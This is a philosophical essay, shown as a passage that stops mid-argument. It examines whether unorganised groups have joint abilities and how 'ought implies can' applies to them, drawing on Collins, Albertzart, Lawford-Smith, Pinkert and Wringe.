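# What uncoordinated groups can do together, and whether "ought implies can" applies to them

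## What does it mean to say that several people "can" do something together?

A collective ability is an ability that several people have together. People readily ascribe such abilities in ordinary speech. One of two friends facing a heavy table says "we can carry it". A health minister says "we can end the pandemic", meaning that enough distancing and vaccination would end it. A campaigner warns that humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable. The subject belongs to the philosophy of action, but much of the interest in it comes from ethics. If "we" have a duty to end world poverty, then presumably "we" are able to end it, but it is unclear who has that ability or what having it consists in. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint Abilities*, is surprised that philosophers have written so little about collective ability, given how often moral and political arguments rely on it.

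The sentences about the table, the pandemic and the Earth have the same grammar but describe very different situations. The friends can see each other, agree on a plan and lift on a count of three. Ending a pandemic would take small contributions, at home or at a clinic, from millions of people, most of whom will never meet. Billions of people could ruin the Earth without anyone intending to, as a side effect of things they do for other reasons. An explanation of "can" that works for the table may therefore fail for the pandemic or the Earth. Some of the difficulty has nothing to do with groups, though, because "can" is hard to explain even when the subject is one person.

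### The senses of "can"

In its weakest sense, "can" expresses logical possibility, which means that the thing could happen without contradiction. Physical (or "nomological") possibility is a little stronger and means that the laws of nature allow it. Neither amounts to an ability. The laws of nature allow a person with no training to play a sonata without a wrong note, but she still lacks the ability to play it.

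The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass has a disposition to break, but it has no abilities, because it is not an agent. The power to speak French is an ability, but the power to understand it is not, because understanding a sentence is not usually something one does. Many true sentences with "can", such as "Smoking can cause cancer", fall outside this definition. The people in a closed room can raise its carbon dioxide level by breathing, but Albertzart classes this as a mere "potentiality" that they have together, because they perform no action of raising it. The campaigner's warning about humanity may also fall outside the definition, depending on how much one requires for something to count as an action.

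Someone who has just rolled a six with a fair die was able to do so in a weak sense, since she did. But she lacked the stronger kind of ability that the philosopher Alfred Mele calls intentional ability, because she didn't control the result. Intentional ability is mostly what matters in ethics, and a group that succeeds by luck may lack it, just as an individual may.

Even when two people both have the control that "can" requires, they may be in very different positions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a trained tennis player standing at the service line, racquet in hand, with an equally trained player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, because they have learned how and have not lost the skill. Only the player on the court has the specific ability, since nothing prevents her from serving now. Similarly, I may know how to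 ride a bike but be unable to ride one this afternoon because my leg is in plaster or I have no bike. An opportunity is the part of the circumstances that lies outside the person, such as the bike, the road and a free half-hour. Some philosophers explain specific ability as general ability plus opportunity. Others explain general ability as having the specific ability across a range of circumstances.

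The circumstances that a specific ability depends on can include other people. Albertzart imagines a ballet dancer, Hanno, who has the general ability to dance a pas de deux with partners of a certain height, weight and training. Jane is such a partner, but she has broken her leg, so Hanno lacks the specific ability to dance with her, although nothing about him has changed. A conditional individual ability is one that a person has if certain others do their parts. Most of what people can do "together" involves abilities of this kind.

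Philosophers have long tried to explain ability in terms of trying. On the simplest version, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. A good golfer who misses an easy putt is a counterexample, because she had the ability to sink it but tried and failed. A defender can reply that she lacked only the specific ability to sink it on that occasion, but this reply depends on the distinction between general and specific ability. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, propose a more flexible condition. John can swim across the river if some action is practically available to him such that he swims across if he tries to perform that action. Both versions are harder to state for a group. Each of the friends can try to lift an end of the table, and we can easily describe them as trying to carry it. It is much less clear what it would mean for the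 population of a country to try to end a pandemic.

### Which facts a speaker holds fixed

A different approach treats "can" as a restricted kind of possibility. David Lewis gave the best-known statement of this view in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), where he wrote that to say something can happen is to say that its happening is compatible with certain facts. Context determines which facts are relevant, though not always precisely. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allowed it, but not in the sense that also takes into account his lack of training in the language. Both statements about Lewis are true because each is relative to a different set of facts.

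Under this rule, holding more facts fixed can take abilities away but can never add any, because an action compatible with a set of facts is also compatible with any part of that set. If a speaker holds fixed everything that is true, including what people will do, then nobody can do anything except what they actually do. Lewis thought that fatalists exploit this. He was not going to vote Republican the following autumn, and a fatalist might infer that he could not, because it was already true in 1548 that he would not. Lewis replied that this apparent fact about 1548 is really a fact about the future, and that facts about the future do not count when people ordinarily ask what someone can do.

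The linguist Angelika Kratzer built a general theory of "must" and "can" on the same idea. In Kratzer (1977), *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, "must" expresses what follows from a body of facts or rules, and "can" expresses what is compatible with one. A phrase beginning "in view of" specifies the facts or rules. Menéndez-Benito (2007), in lecture notes on Kratzer's work, gives the examples that John must go to jail in view of what the law provides, and that he must sneeze in view of the present state of his nose. On this theory "must" has the same meaning in both sentences, and speakers usually leave their hearers to work out which facts or rules are meant.

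The same device can account for general and specific ability. Suppose a thief has taken Jane's bike. Jane can ride a bike in view of her body and training, but she can't in view of those facts and the theft.

Garrett (2026) objects to the theory in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, taking Lewis to mean *logical* compatibility. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, since there is no contradiction in a person simply starting to speak it. A defender could add to the list of facts the generalisation that nobody speaks a language without learning it, but would then have to say which general truths belong on the list alongside the particular facts about Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records another worry, that although a speaker's interests may well affect what "can" means on an occasion, it seems odd that they should affect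 what Jane is able to do.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised a further problem, about control. If I am asked to draw a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, I can do it every time. But I can't draw a red card on request, or a black one. Suppose "I can do it" meant only that I do it in at least one permitted possible situation. Any situation in which I draw a red-or-black card is one in which I draw a red card or one in which I draw a black card, so I would have to have at least one of the two narrower abilities. Some logicians respond by requiring success across a whole set of situations instead of in a single one. The card case counts against a bare compatibility test as a full analysis of ability, but not against Lewis's observation that the truth of a sentence with "can" varies with the facts being considered.

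That observation clears up many disputes about what "we" can do. A country can end its epidemic, given how many doses are in its freezers and how well they work, but perhaps it can't if we also take into account that a third of the population will refuse the injection. Two people who disagree about the minister's sentence may agree on all these facts and differ only over whether the refusals should count in deciding what the country can do. Philosophers disagree about that too.

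### Who "we" are

A sentence about several people may apply to them one at a time or all together. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe contrasts "the students entered the building", which normally implies that each student entered it, with "the students surrounded the building", which doesn't imply that any one student surrounded it. Logicians call the first distributive predication and the second non-distributive predication. "Can" allows both. If you and I can both crochet, we share an ability only in the sense that each of us has it. If several people can lift a rock that none of them could shift alone, they have that ability non-distributively.

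When several people can do something together, logic does not require that the ability belong to a further thing, "the group". A plural predicate can be true of several things without being true of something they compose. For example, students can surround a building together without there being an additional object that surrounds it.

Some groups, however, are group agents. Such a group, for example a firm or a state, has procedures that let it form beliefs, make decisions and act on them as one. In his work on corporations, the philosopher Peter French required a group agent to have a corporate decision structure. When people say that Amazon can improve its working conditions, they mean that the company could decide to do so and carry out the decision. Albertzart therefore treats a group agent as a very large individual, and its abilities as individual abilities. An unorganised group, such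 as the passengers on a bus or all the consumers of beef, has no shared procedure for deciding or acting as one. In what follows, "joint ability" means a collective ability of agents who do not form a group agent.

People can act jointly without forming a group agent. Two people who go for a walk together act jointly, but it would be strange to say that they had created a third agent. A group agent can also act without its members acting jointly. The employees of a multinational may be too many, and know too little about one another's plans, to act jointly as two walkers do, but the firm can still act through its procedures. Some philosophers disagree and count any group that can act jointly as a group agent. Wringe thinks this view is far too permissive if it means that several people form an agent whenever they can bring something about. For example, Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn, who led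 opposing parties in the 2017 British general election, may well have been able to make the result close, but that would hardly have made them an agent.

Humanity has no decision structure of the kind French had in mind, though a world state or a worldwide federation might provide one. Since neither exists, Wringe assumes for the sake of argument that humanity is not a group agent, and he holds that anyone who claims otherwise has a heavy burden of proof.

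Joint ability is also different from the need for more than one person. Some tasks need two people by definition, such as getting married or dancing a pas de deux. Others need two because of the circumstances, as when a table is too heavy for one person to carry. The philosopher Seumas Miller reserves the term "joint ability" for things that the individuals could not do by themselves. Albertzart objects with the case of Adam and Bertrand, who carry a table across a room together. Adam could carry it alone if he had slept well, and Bertrand could if he had eaten a proper breakfast. Miller's usage implies that they lose their joint ability on the days when they are strongest, which is hard to believe. It would also exclude some morally interesting cases. A woman who could keep a homeless shelter open by giving up most of her income might be right to think that her neighbours should share the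 cost. She and her neighbours can pay for it together whether or not she could pay for it alone.

### "Ought implies can" and the impossibility excuse

Most moral philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", though a few doubt it. In the version that Albertzart takes from the philosopher Peter Vranas, an agent has a moral duty to do something at a given time only if the agent has, at that time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Write *O* for "the agent ought to do it" and *C* for "the agent can do it", and the principle is:

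*O* → *C*

Logic then delivers the contrapositive, which runs from inability to the absence of a duty:

not-*C* → not-*O*

People use the contrapositive whenever they answer an alleged obligation with "I can't". Wringe calls this reply an impossibility excuse. In Wringe's example, a friend texts me that I have a moral obligation to come to a political demonstration, and I text back that I can't because I am locked in a bathroom without a key. If that is true, I have no obligation to come. The word "excuse" may mislead here, since I am denying that I have the duty, not admitting a wrong and asking for leniency.

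The example also helps show which sense of "can" the principle involves. My attending the demonstration is consistent with logic and the laws of physics, and I have the general ability to walk down a street and hold a placard, but my excuse is still good. So the principle requires something close to specific ability, though the act need not be easy. If the bathroom door is so flimsy that I could knock it down with a shove, I can attend after all, and the excuse fails.

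All this is fairly clear for one person behind one door, but nobody is in a position to decide for an unorganised group. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, whose reading of the principle Wringe discusses, takes "can" to mean that one can try to do the thing and is reasonably likely to succeed. Albertzart holds that ability requires control, so whoever is able to do something can also choose whether to do it. A firm meets these conditions because its board can vote, but a million strangers have no board. Each of them can try to do her own part and can choose whether to do it, but it is not obvious that their separate choices amount to a choice by the group. Deliberating together would not solve this problem alone because, as Albertzart notes, joint deliberation is itself a joint action and already presupposes a joint ability.

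One response is that it is a mistake to look for a decider. On this view, when a duty is supposed to fall on many people, "can" should have the sense in which the rock-lifters can lift their rock without a chairman. The choice between these readings changes who has an excuse. Suppose an epidemic lasts a year because too few people kept their distance. Any one resident can truthfully say "I could not have ended it". If the residents say "*we* could not have ended it", they are right if ability requires someone who could have decided for them all, but they may be wrong if it is enough that their separate actions would together have stopped the disease.

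## When do individual abilities add up to an ability of the group?

Anyone who thinks that the residents could have ended their epidemic, although nobody could have decided for them all, needs to explain how what each resident could do adds up to something they could do together. The simplest method starts with what each member can do. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, illustrates it with a furniture removal company whose four members drop a piano in a stairwell, trapping a child who will die unless someone lifts it off soon. None of the men can lift it alone. To find out whether the company can, Lawford-Smith identifies the required action and asks whether each member can do his part. Each man can take a share of the weight suited to his strength, and if they all do so the piano will rise, so the company can lift it. The company could not lift it if all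 four men were extraordinarily weak, or if there were only two members and the job took four.

On this account, groups have abilities because their members do, not the other way round. Germany could beat England at the 2010 World Cup because Bastian Schweinsteiger and his teammates had their abilities, but Germany's ability did not give Schweinsteiger the ability to beat England. A group also doesn't have every ability that its members have. Kewa can turn a triple somersault, but that is no reason to think that the company Kewa belongs to can.

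Lawford-Smith also argues that the German military probably could not have overthrown Hitler. It had weapons, strategic training and access to him, so it seems the group most likely to have succeeded. But informants were everywhere, the penalty for treason was in all likelihood death, and a soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in the wrong person. Nobody physically stopped the soldiers from plotting, and any of them could have started recklessly, but Lawford-Smith thinks that for all practical purposes they were unable to plot a coup.

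Lawford-Smith treats the two cases differently. She credits Kewa with the ability to carry his share of the piano on the assumption that the others carry theirs, since a man lifting one corner alone is not carrying a quarter of the piano. But she judges each soldier among the comrades he actually had. If she assumed instead that every other soldier was doing his part, there would be no informants and nobody to carry out an execution. She may have a good reason to treat the cases differently, because the removers can bend down together and watch one another do it, while a coup needs someone to start recruiting before he knows whom he can trust. Still, we can't say whether each member can do his part until we specify what the other members are doing.

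The paper concerns organised collectives. Lawford-Smith holds that a collective needs some formal or informal way of making decisions, and that we can't create one by drawing a line around an arbitrary set of people. But she tests the removers' ability only by what each man can lift. Four equally strong strangers who happened to be on the stairs could lift the same four shares. She did not extend the result to such people, and Albertzart quotes a later paper in which she denies that unorganised groups can do anything.

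### Collins's analysis for unorganised groups

The philosopher Stephanie Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, does extend the upward method to unorganised groups, such as humanity or everyone who emits carbon. On her analysis, an unorganised group has the ability to produce an outcome if and only if each member is able to perform behaviours that are part of a pattern, across the group, that will robustly secure the outcome. "Behaviours" include habits and deliberate omissions as well as actions, but they must ultimately come from the members' intentions or choices. A pattern assigns behaviours to each member, and it is robust to the degree that it would still bring about the outcome if circumstances differed slightly.

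Her examples range from fairly unified groups to completely scattered ones. The mob at the US Capitol was able to storm it, although its members had diverse motives and no procedure for making decisions as a group. People who buy and sell milk are able to standardise its price, although most of them never think about the price level. Humanity is able to make the Earth uninhabitable. The members of these groups need not know that they are contributing to anything.

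Collins's first reason for saying that the group has an ability here, instead of just listing what each person can do, is the relations between its members. Jacob and Joe can each push towards the Capitol doors, but storming the building requires the members to push at the same time, and neither man can ensure that the other does. A list of what each could do alone leaves out this synchronisation, which is a fact about them together.

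Collins also argues from multiple realisability, the idea that different arrangements of individuals can underlie the same ability. If I can no longer afford to fly but someone else acquires the means to cut down a forest, humanity is still able to ruin the planet. Ascribing one ability to humanity makes this easier to track than updating a list of individual abilities whenever a member's circumstances change. It also gives a more unified explanation of what happens. Each trader's greed and thoughtlessness can only partly explain a standard milk price, because the traders did not act in isolation. Collins thinks these considerations support group abilities, but she does not claim that any of them proves that a group has one.

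Collins thinks that the word "ability" helps to distinguish what people's choices produce from what happens without them. This is her reply to a sceptic who says that "the mob can storm the Capitol" means only that a storming is possible or likely, as when someone says that a volcano can erupt. A passage through a forest may exist because the plants happened to leave a gap, or because thousands of people trod them down over the years, each for her own reasons. Nobody intended to make the passage, and no single walker could have made it, but we still want to know whether people's choices produced it. On this view, volcanoes have no abilities because they do not consist of agents. Some powers of groups of people are not abilities either. Collins and her mother can hear each other when they are close by, but they can't choose to stop. They can also make eye contact, which is an ability they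 have together because either of them can avoid it by closing her eyes.

### Do the parts have to fit together?

Collins's formula has an ambiguity that none of her examples reveals. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow lane and neither driver can brake. They will pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Ines's steering is damaged so that she can only keep left, and Omar's so that he can only keep right. Each driver can do their part in a pattern of actions that would secure a safe passing, Ines in "both keep left" and Omar in "both keep right". But they can't both do their parts in the same pattern, so they will collide.

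We can state the two possible readings of the formula as follows:

- Loose reading: for each member, there is a pattern that would robustly secure the outcome and in which that member can do her part.
- Tight reading: there is a pattern that would robustly secure the outcome and in which every member can do her part.

Only the loose reading gives Ines and Omar the ability to pass safely, so we should prefer the tight one. The tight reading still allows many suitable patterns, as Collins wants. If a company has eight removers and any four of them can lift the piano, there are 70 ways to choose the four. The group needs only one of these patterns to be available, although more may help if somebody falls ill. Whether the eight could settle on a pattern in time depends on what each of them knows or believes, which Collins does not treat as part of ability.

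The tight reading still needs a further condition, that the members can all do their parts together. Each of a bank's depositors can withdraw her savings this afternoon, so each can do her part in the single pattern "everyone withdraws", but the bank doesn't keep enough cash for all of them to do it. Even if one thinks that an impossible pattern secures nothing, it is better to state the condition explicitly, because it is easy to assert that something would follow if the impossible happened. The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher states it in a definition that Albertzart quotes, which requires the members' contributions to be "compossible", that is, possible together. With these repairs, a group can produce an outcome if there is at least one pattern such that each member can do her part, they can all do their parts together, and their doing so would robustly secure the outcome.

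The words "each member" raise another problem for large groups, because many members have nothing useful to do. Collins imagines two investigative journalists, Anna and Berta, who each know a different scandalous fact about the government. If both facts came out, the government would fall. A third journalist, Carol, knows nothing scandalous. Collins says that the three are able to bring the government down, and that Carol's part is to stay out of the way. She accepts that humanity is then able to bring it down too, though saying so would usually be pointless.

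But not everyone can stay out of the way in the sense Collins needs, because she holds that abilities concern behaviour that comes from intentions or choices. A newborn baby doesn't interfere with Anna and Berta, but it isn't choosing not to. If every member must have an ability to contribute, then humanity, which includes newborns, isn't able to do anything, even ruin the Earth. Collins could avoid this by requiring only that enough members can do their parts, and treating everyone else as part of the circumstances. The revised analysis would still involve people's choices, but it would no longer depend on exactly who counts as part of "we".

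### Degrees of ability

On Collins's analysis, ability comes in degrees because robustness does. She says that the East German people were more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if and only if the people of 1989 would have secured its fall more robustly. Suppose that in most versions of 1969, Soviet tanks would have met crowds like those of 1989, as they had met crowds in Prague the year before. Then the East Germans of 1969 were less able to bring down the Wall, even if each of them was just as capable of marching.

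The comparison covers only situations in which people do their parts, so it does not measure how likely they are to do them. Collins gives the example of everyone on the planet who can touch their nose doing so at 4 p.m. next Tuesday. This will not happen, because hardly anyone has a reason to join in. But if aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless we did it, nobody would wonder whether we could. Collins thinks it is politically important that we can't claim to be unable to do something when we are merely unwilling.

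Collins thinks that no number could settle how robust a pattern must be before the group counts as able. The cut-off probably varies with context and with what is at stake, and some cases will be vague, just as it may be vague whether a man is bald. If some neighbours' sandbags would hold back a river in 80 out of 100 variations on tonight's weather, an official deciding whether to evacuate a hospital may deny that the neighbours can hold it back, while the captain of a cricket club, worried about his pitch, may say that they can. The neighbours' powers still do not depend on who is asking, because both speakers accept the same figure and differ only over how high it must be for "can" to apply.

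If a duty is something that one either has or lacks, anyone who combines Collins's analysis with "ought implies can" needs a cut-off for counting as able. People with different stakes in the matter may draw it in different places.

How robust an outcome is also depends on how we describe it. Collins thinks that in early 1989 there was probably an ability to make the Berlin Wall fall, but no ability to make it fall *on 9 November 1989*. No group had a pattern of actions available that would have robustly led to its fall on that date. Adding detail to the description of an outcome can never make it more robust under a given pattern, because every situation in which the Wall falls on 9 November is also one in which it falls.

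Taking detail away can make success too easy. Whatever pattern of actions humanity adopts tonight, the sun will rise tomorrow in practically every variation on the circumstances, yet humanity can't make the sun rise. So "secure" in Collins's analysis has to mean that the members' behaviour helps to bring the outcome about, not merely that the outcome reliably follows it.

### Why success does not prove ability

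Southwood and Wiens argue in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”* that what people achieve was not always feasible beforehand, because some achievements are flukes. They are rejecting a premise of a common political argument, which they call the Appeal to History. In one example of that argument, abolishing slavery seemed hopeless to many people in the eighteenth century but must have been feasible, because it happened, so ending world poverty may be feasible too.

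They define an outcome as a fluke if it comes about in too small a proportion of the possible situations in which the stated circumstances hold. In March 1944 Nicholas Alkemade, a British rear gunner, jumped from a burning bomber without a parachute. He fell about 18,000 feet into pine trees and snow and sprained a leg. He was trying to survive and he did, but with almost any change in the wind, his position or the trees, he would have died. His survival would still count as a fluke even if the laws of nature and the exact state of the world had determined it in advance, because the test varies small details of that state while keeping the broader circumstances the same.

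Southwood and Wiens defend the claim that nothing fluky is feasible mainly by arguing that people who appeal to history have to accept it. Suppose, as in a later paper by Lawford-Smith, that an outcome is feasible whenever someone can take a step that gives it any chance above zero. Then a bankrupt mining company that needs 10 billion dollars by next week can feasibly survive, because a board member can buy a lottery ticket. It is also hard to believe that people in the eighteenth century ever thought abolition infeasible in this sense, since they would have had to think that every step with any chance of leading to it was impossible. The Appeal to History would then lose the surprising examples on which it relies. This argument doesn't show that every useful sense of "can" excludes flukes, and Southwood and Wiens don't claim that it does. Collins nevertheless applies the same reasoning to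 ability, and the case for doing so is good, because we don't normally say that a man who has survived one fall from a bomber has the ability to survive such falls.

Southwood and Wiens do not say that abolition was a fluke. They think we would have to study how it came about, including the campaigns that changed what people thought, and compare the mechanisms involved with those available for what we now hope to achieve. They also allow for duties to *try*. Alkemade could hardly have been obliged to survive, but he may have been obliged to jump, since he had little to lose and his family had much to gain.

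### Fifty people playing darts

Southwood and Wiens describe some tipsy, short-sighted philosophers who are so hopeless at darts that it would be a fluke if even one of them hit the bull's eye. Collins adapts the example by imagining fifty philosophers at a conference and asking whether they can produce the outcome in which *each* of them hits the bull's eye tonight.

To see how much the outcome matters, suppose that each player throws one dart and hits the bull's eye one time in ten, whatever the others do. The chance that all fifty hit is 0.1 multiplied by itself fifty times, or 10⁻⁵⁰. The chance that all fifty miss is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, so the chance that at least one hits is about 0.995. The two chances move further apart as players join:

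| Number of players | Chance that every player hits | Chance that at least one hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.52 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.88 |
| 50 | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.995 |

Collins denies that the fifty players have the ability to all hit the bull's eye. Each can do their part, which is to throw towards the bull's eye, but if they all do so, at least one will miss in most nearby possibilities, so this pattern of actions does not robustly secure the outcome. A pattern in which each player threw at exactly the right angle and speed would succeed every time, but the players can't adopt it because none of them can throw that precisely at will. Reliability also falls quickly when success depends on everyone. Even if each player hit 99 times out of 100, all fifty would hit together only about 60 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance that all fifty hit, each would need to hit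 about 998 times out of 1,000.

Albertzart reverses the example and considers the outcome that *at least one* dart hits the bull's eye. She imagines a large crowd of unskilled players who throw without coordinating. Each can throw a dart towards the board, and with enough players the crowd robustly secures a hit. So Collins has to say that the crowd is able to hit the bull's eye. Albertzart thinks this is false, because a high probability is not an ability. She compares the crowd to Elena, who lives and plays the lottery for ever. Elena is practically certain to win the jackpot at some point, but she has no ability to select the right numbers.

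I don't think this comparison settles the matter. Selecting the right numbers for a given draw is different from winning at least once. Elena can't select the right numbers, but it is much less clear that she can't win at least once, since she has a method that will work and can choose whether to use it. Similarly, someone who has forgotten the code to a three-digit bicycle lock can open it by trying all 1,000 combinations, even though she can't pick the right one on her first attempt. If fifty bad players needed one dart in the bull's eye to win a prize, they could agree to throw one each and would be nearly certain to win. It would be natural for them to say "we can do this", even though they wouldn't know whose dart would hit.

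Albertzart's objection is stronger when the players have made no such agreement. Suppose the fifty are strangers who throw on different evenings and don't know that anyone is keeping count. A hit is just as probable as before, but nobody has chosen the method of throwing many darts, and nobody can call it off. If ability requires control, then Collins's account is too permissive, because a pattern can be robust without anyone controlling whether it occurs. Southwood and Wiens avoid this problem because they say only that feasible outcomes are never flukes, which leaves open whether all reliable outcomes are feasible.

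### Joint ability as a relation between agents

Albertzart concludes that Collins has separated ability from both control and action, because several people can produce an outcome without choosing it as a single agent would and without acting together.

On Albertzart's own account, joint ability is a relation between two or more agents who are able to perform a joint action. If Paul and Quentin are jointly able to lift a piano, then Paul is able to lift it with Quentin and Quentin is able to lift it with Paul. Each of these is a conditional individual ability, and the pair has no additional ability of its own. A surgeon's ability to operate on a patient also involves another person, but it is not part of a joint ability, because the patient does not perform the operation with her.

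In Albertzart's example, two ballet dancers, Hanno and Jane, have matching general abilities that make them jointly able to dance a pas de deux when neither is injured. This gives each of them the specific ability to dance it with the other. Albertzart holds that Hanno's ability to dance with Jane depends on her willingness as well as her skill, though the willingness requirement is contested.

On this account, each individual again has a choice. Once the others are doing their parts, Hanno can choose whether to dance with them. But a person who controls whether he takes part doesn't always control the result. Paul and Quentin can each prevent the piano from rising by letting go. In the company of eight removers, if four are already lifting, a fifth can choose whether to join them but not whether the piano rises. Among a million people, each controls almost nothing except her own participation.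 Albertzart accepts that nobody controls whether the others contribute, and regards this as a distinctive feature of joint ability that her account should reflect.

Whether a group has a joint ability also depends on what counts as a joint action. Albertzart does not choose between the rival theories, but notes that most of them require a shared goal or plan, together with some awareness of the others' intentions to contribute and some responsiveness to them. People who separately wear a path across a lawn meet none of these conditions, so they have a joint potential to damage the lawn but no joint ability to do so. The same is true of the uncoordinated dart players.

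The account may seem to divide abilities too finely. A relation between 100 people is not the same relation as one between 99, so it might seem that a group must lose its ability when a completely ineffective member leaves. Albertzart replies that the two groups can have the same *type* of joint ability, which will often be all that matters in practice. She considers the fine distinctions an advantage when we assign responsibility, because anyone who says what "we" can do about poverty then has to explain which people can do what, and with whom.

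### How much can "we" still do?

The obvious objection to Albertzart's account is that it implies "we" can do much less than we say. Comparatively well-off people in industrial countries do not perform joint actions as a body, so on her account they have no joint ability to mitigate climate change or end world poverty, the examples with which she introduces the topic. She replies that such talk is not nonsense. In many cases people who say "we can" mean a mere potential, as when we say that a crowd of bad players can hit the bull's eye. In others they may mean an iterated ability, for example that some members could act together to turn the group into an agent that could then solve the problem. She adds that even if the group lacks an ability, and therefore a duty, states, firms and individuals still have duties.

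Albertzart's reply works well for some of Collins's examples. Little seems to be lost if we say that milk traders have a potential, not an ability, to standardise the price, since none of them is trying to. The reply works less well for the health minister who says "we can end the pandemic". Albertzart also uses "potential" for the effect of people's breathing on the air in a closed room, but vaccination differs from breathing in ways that matter to the minister's audience. People can choose whether to be vaccinated, they can do it in order to help end the pandemic, and hearing that others are doing the same can influence them. Albertzart allows that the potentials of large groups often depend on what individuals can do, but calling both cases "potential" hides the differences that make the minister's sentence worth saying.

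Collins and Albertzart disagree less about ethics than their definitions suggest. Collins distinguishes ability as such from the ability that matters for "ought implies can", and concedes that the second kind may have to be one that can be exercised willingly. She also thinks that large unorganised groups have no obligations, because they can't make decisions. So she would not conclude that the traders could have a duty to standardise milk prices just because they are able to. Albertzart does not rule out joint action by a large number of people, since some theories of joint action allow for it.

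The people the minister addresses fall between the traders and the dancers. They are unorganised, but if enough of them adopted the minister's goal and took the injection for that reason, their success would be neither a fluke nor a side effect of pursuing other goals. Whether they are already able to succeed in this way depends partly on what each needs to know about the others.

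## Must the members know what to do and how their parts fit together?

A group can have an effective pattern of actions available without any of its members knowing about it. Suppose faulty electronic locks have trapped three people in separate offices, and all the doors will open if each person flicks their light switch three times. Each can flick a switch, they can all do it, and the doors would reliably open if they did. So on Collins's analysis, they can get out. Most people would say they are stuck, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can't open it, even though she could turn the dial to any number.

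Felix Pinkert avoids this result in *What We Together Can (Be Required to) Do* (2014) by making the members' beliefs part of joint ability. He wants to defend duties that people hold only together, so he needs a kind of ability that could support such duties.

### Pinkert's definitions

Pinkert's basic notion is immediate joint ability. In the definition that Collins quotes, several agents are immediately jointly able to do something if and only if two conditions hold:

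- Exactly one salient pattern of actions by the relevant agents would amount to their doing it.
- Each relevant agent believes, of the action that is her part in this pattern, that she needs to perform it if they are to do the thing together.

Suppose a storm has brought a tree down on a cyclist, and three walkers come along the road. The trunk has three places to grip, and it will rise only if someone lifts at each. The walkers can all see this, and each thinks the trunk won't move unless she lifts. So they are immediately jointly able to raise it. The people in the offices fail both conditions, since no pattern stands out to them and none has any beliefs about light switches.

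Under this definition, the members' beliefs need not amount to knowledge. Each walker only has to think that lifting won't work without her. She doesn't have to believe that the others will do their parts, or even that lifting will work. The word "relevant" also allows us to ignore a fourth passer-by who is too frail to help.

Now suppose that the trunk is too heavy to lift by hand, but a long beam that three people can carry is lying in the next field. The walkers can't free the cyclist immediately, but they can immediately fetch the beam, and once it is beside the trunk they will all see how to use it as a lever. They have mediated joint ability if they also believe at the start that fetching the beam will make them able to free the cyclist, and that they can't free her without it. If they moved the beam only because it was blocking a path, they might end up able to free her, but they would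 not have had the mediated ability beforehand.

If the beam is behind a jammed gate, which the three can force only by pushing together, the rescue has a further step. Pinkert's general definition, which Albertzart quotes in full, is recursive and covers chains of any length. Agents are jointly able, at a time *t*₁, to do something later if and only if either they meet the conditions for immediate ability with respect to it, or there is some first joint action such that:

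- they are immediately able to perform this first action at *t*₁;
- performing it would make them jointly able, at a later time *t*₂, to do the final thing;
- the relevant members believe at *t*₁ that it would have this effect, and that they will perform it if they are to do the final thing.

The definition of "jointly able" can safely use the term itself because each application moves one step closer to an action that the agents can perform immediately. In the same way, one can define an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Wringe paraphrases Pinkert as requiring the members to believe in every link of the chain from the start. The wording Albertzart quotes is easier to satisfy, since it requires the walkers at the gate to believe that forcing it will make them able to free the cyclist, but not to have worked out yet how to place the lever.

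### Several patterns, and parts that nobody needs to play

Collins objects to the requirement that there be exactly one salient pattern. She thinks having many patterns available is a reason to say a group has an ability, so she finds it strange that a group should have the ability only when there is a single way to exercise it.

Pinkert's condition makes sense for some tasks. Even if both cars on the narrow lane were in good order, they would collide if each driver followed a different pattern. The recursive definition helps here, because the drivers could stop and agree on a side, which would make one pattern salient. But in other tasks, people can follow different patterns without getting in one another's way. Suppose an epidemic will end if seven million of a country's ten million residents get an injection. Any seven million will do, so there are very many patterns and none is salient,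 but nobody has to choose between them.

Pinkert's second condition causes trouble when a group has more members than it needs. Suppose the fallen trunk has room for eight people and five more walkers arrive, all as strong as the first three. Any three could still raise it. If all eight understand this, none of them believes that she in particular has to lift, so on Pinkert's definition they lack the immediate ability that the first three had. They could regain it by choosing three lifters, but it is odd that they should have to when they could all just lift. The same problem arises in the epidemic, because a sensible resident knows that her own injection will almost certainly not decide whether it ends. According to Wringe, Pinkert thinks that the belief condition is met for many global obligations. That is hard to accept unless we weaken "she needs to do it" to something like "it would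 help if enough others did it too".

Collins also objects that many contributors, such as people who buy milk, have no relevant beliefs. So Pinkert's definition doesn't cover everything that Collins calls an ability. But Pinkert is interested in the ability that duties require, and Collins allows that this may be a narrower kind. Wringe's objections are harder to answer this way because he is also concerned with duties.

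### Rescuers who do not expect to succeed

Wringe wants to allow for obligations that fall on humanity as a whole, but the belief condition could rule them out. Even if some series of steps would end world poverty, the people who would have to begin may not believe that any particular first step would lead to that result. So he looks for groups that can do something even though their members lack the required beliefs.

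In Wringe's example Small Steps, a group of rescuers pulls several drowning members of a ship's crew out of the water one after another. At each stage the rescuers can see how to reach the next person, but at the start none of them thinks that they can save everyone. They do save everyone, and Wringe thinks it plausible that they had the ability to do so from the start. In Robust Small Steps, he rules out luck by adding that they also succeed in a range of similar situations. Under Pinkert's recursive definition, the rescuers lack this ability, because the definition requires them to believe at the start that the first rescue will put them in a position to save everyone.

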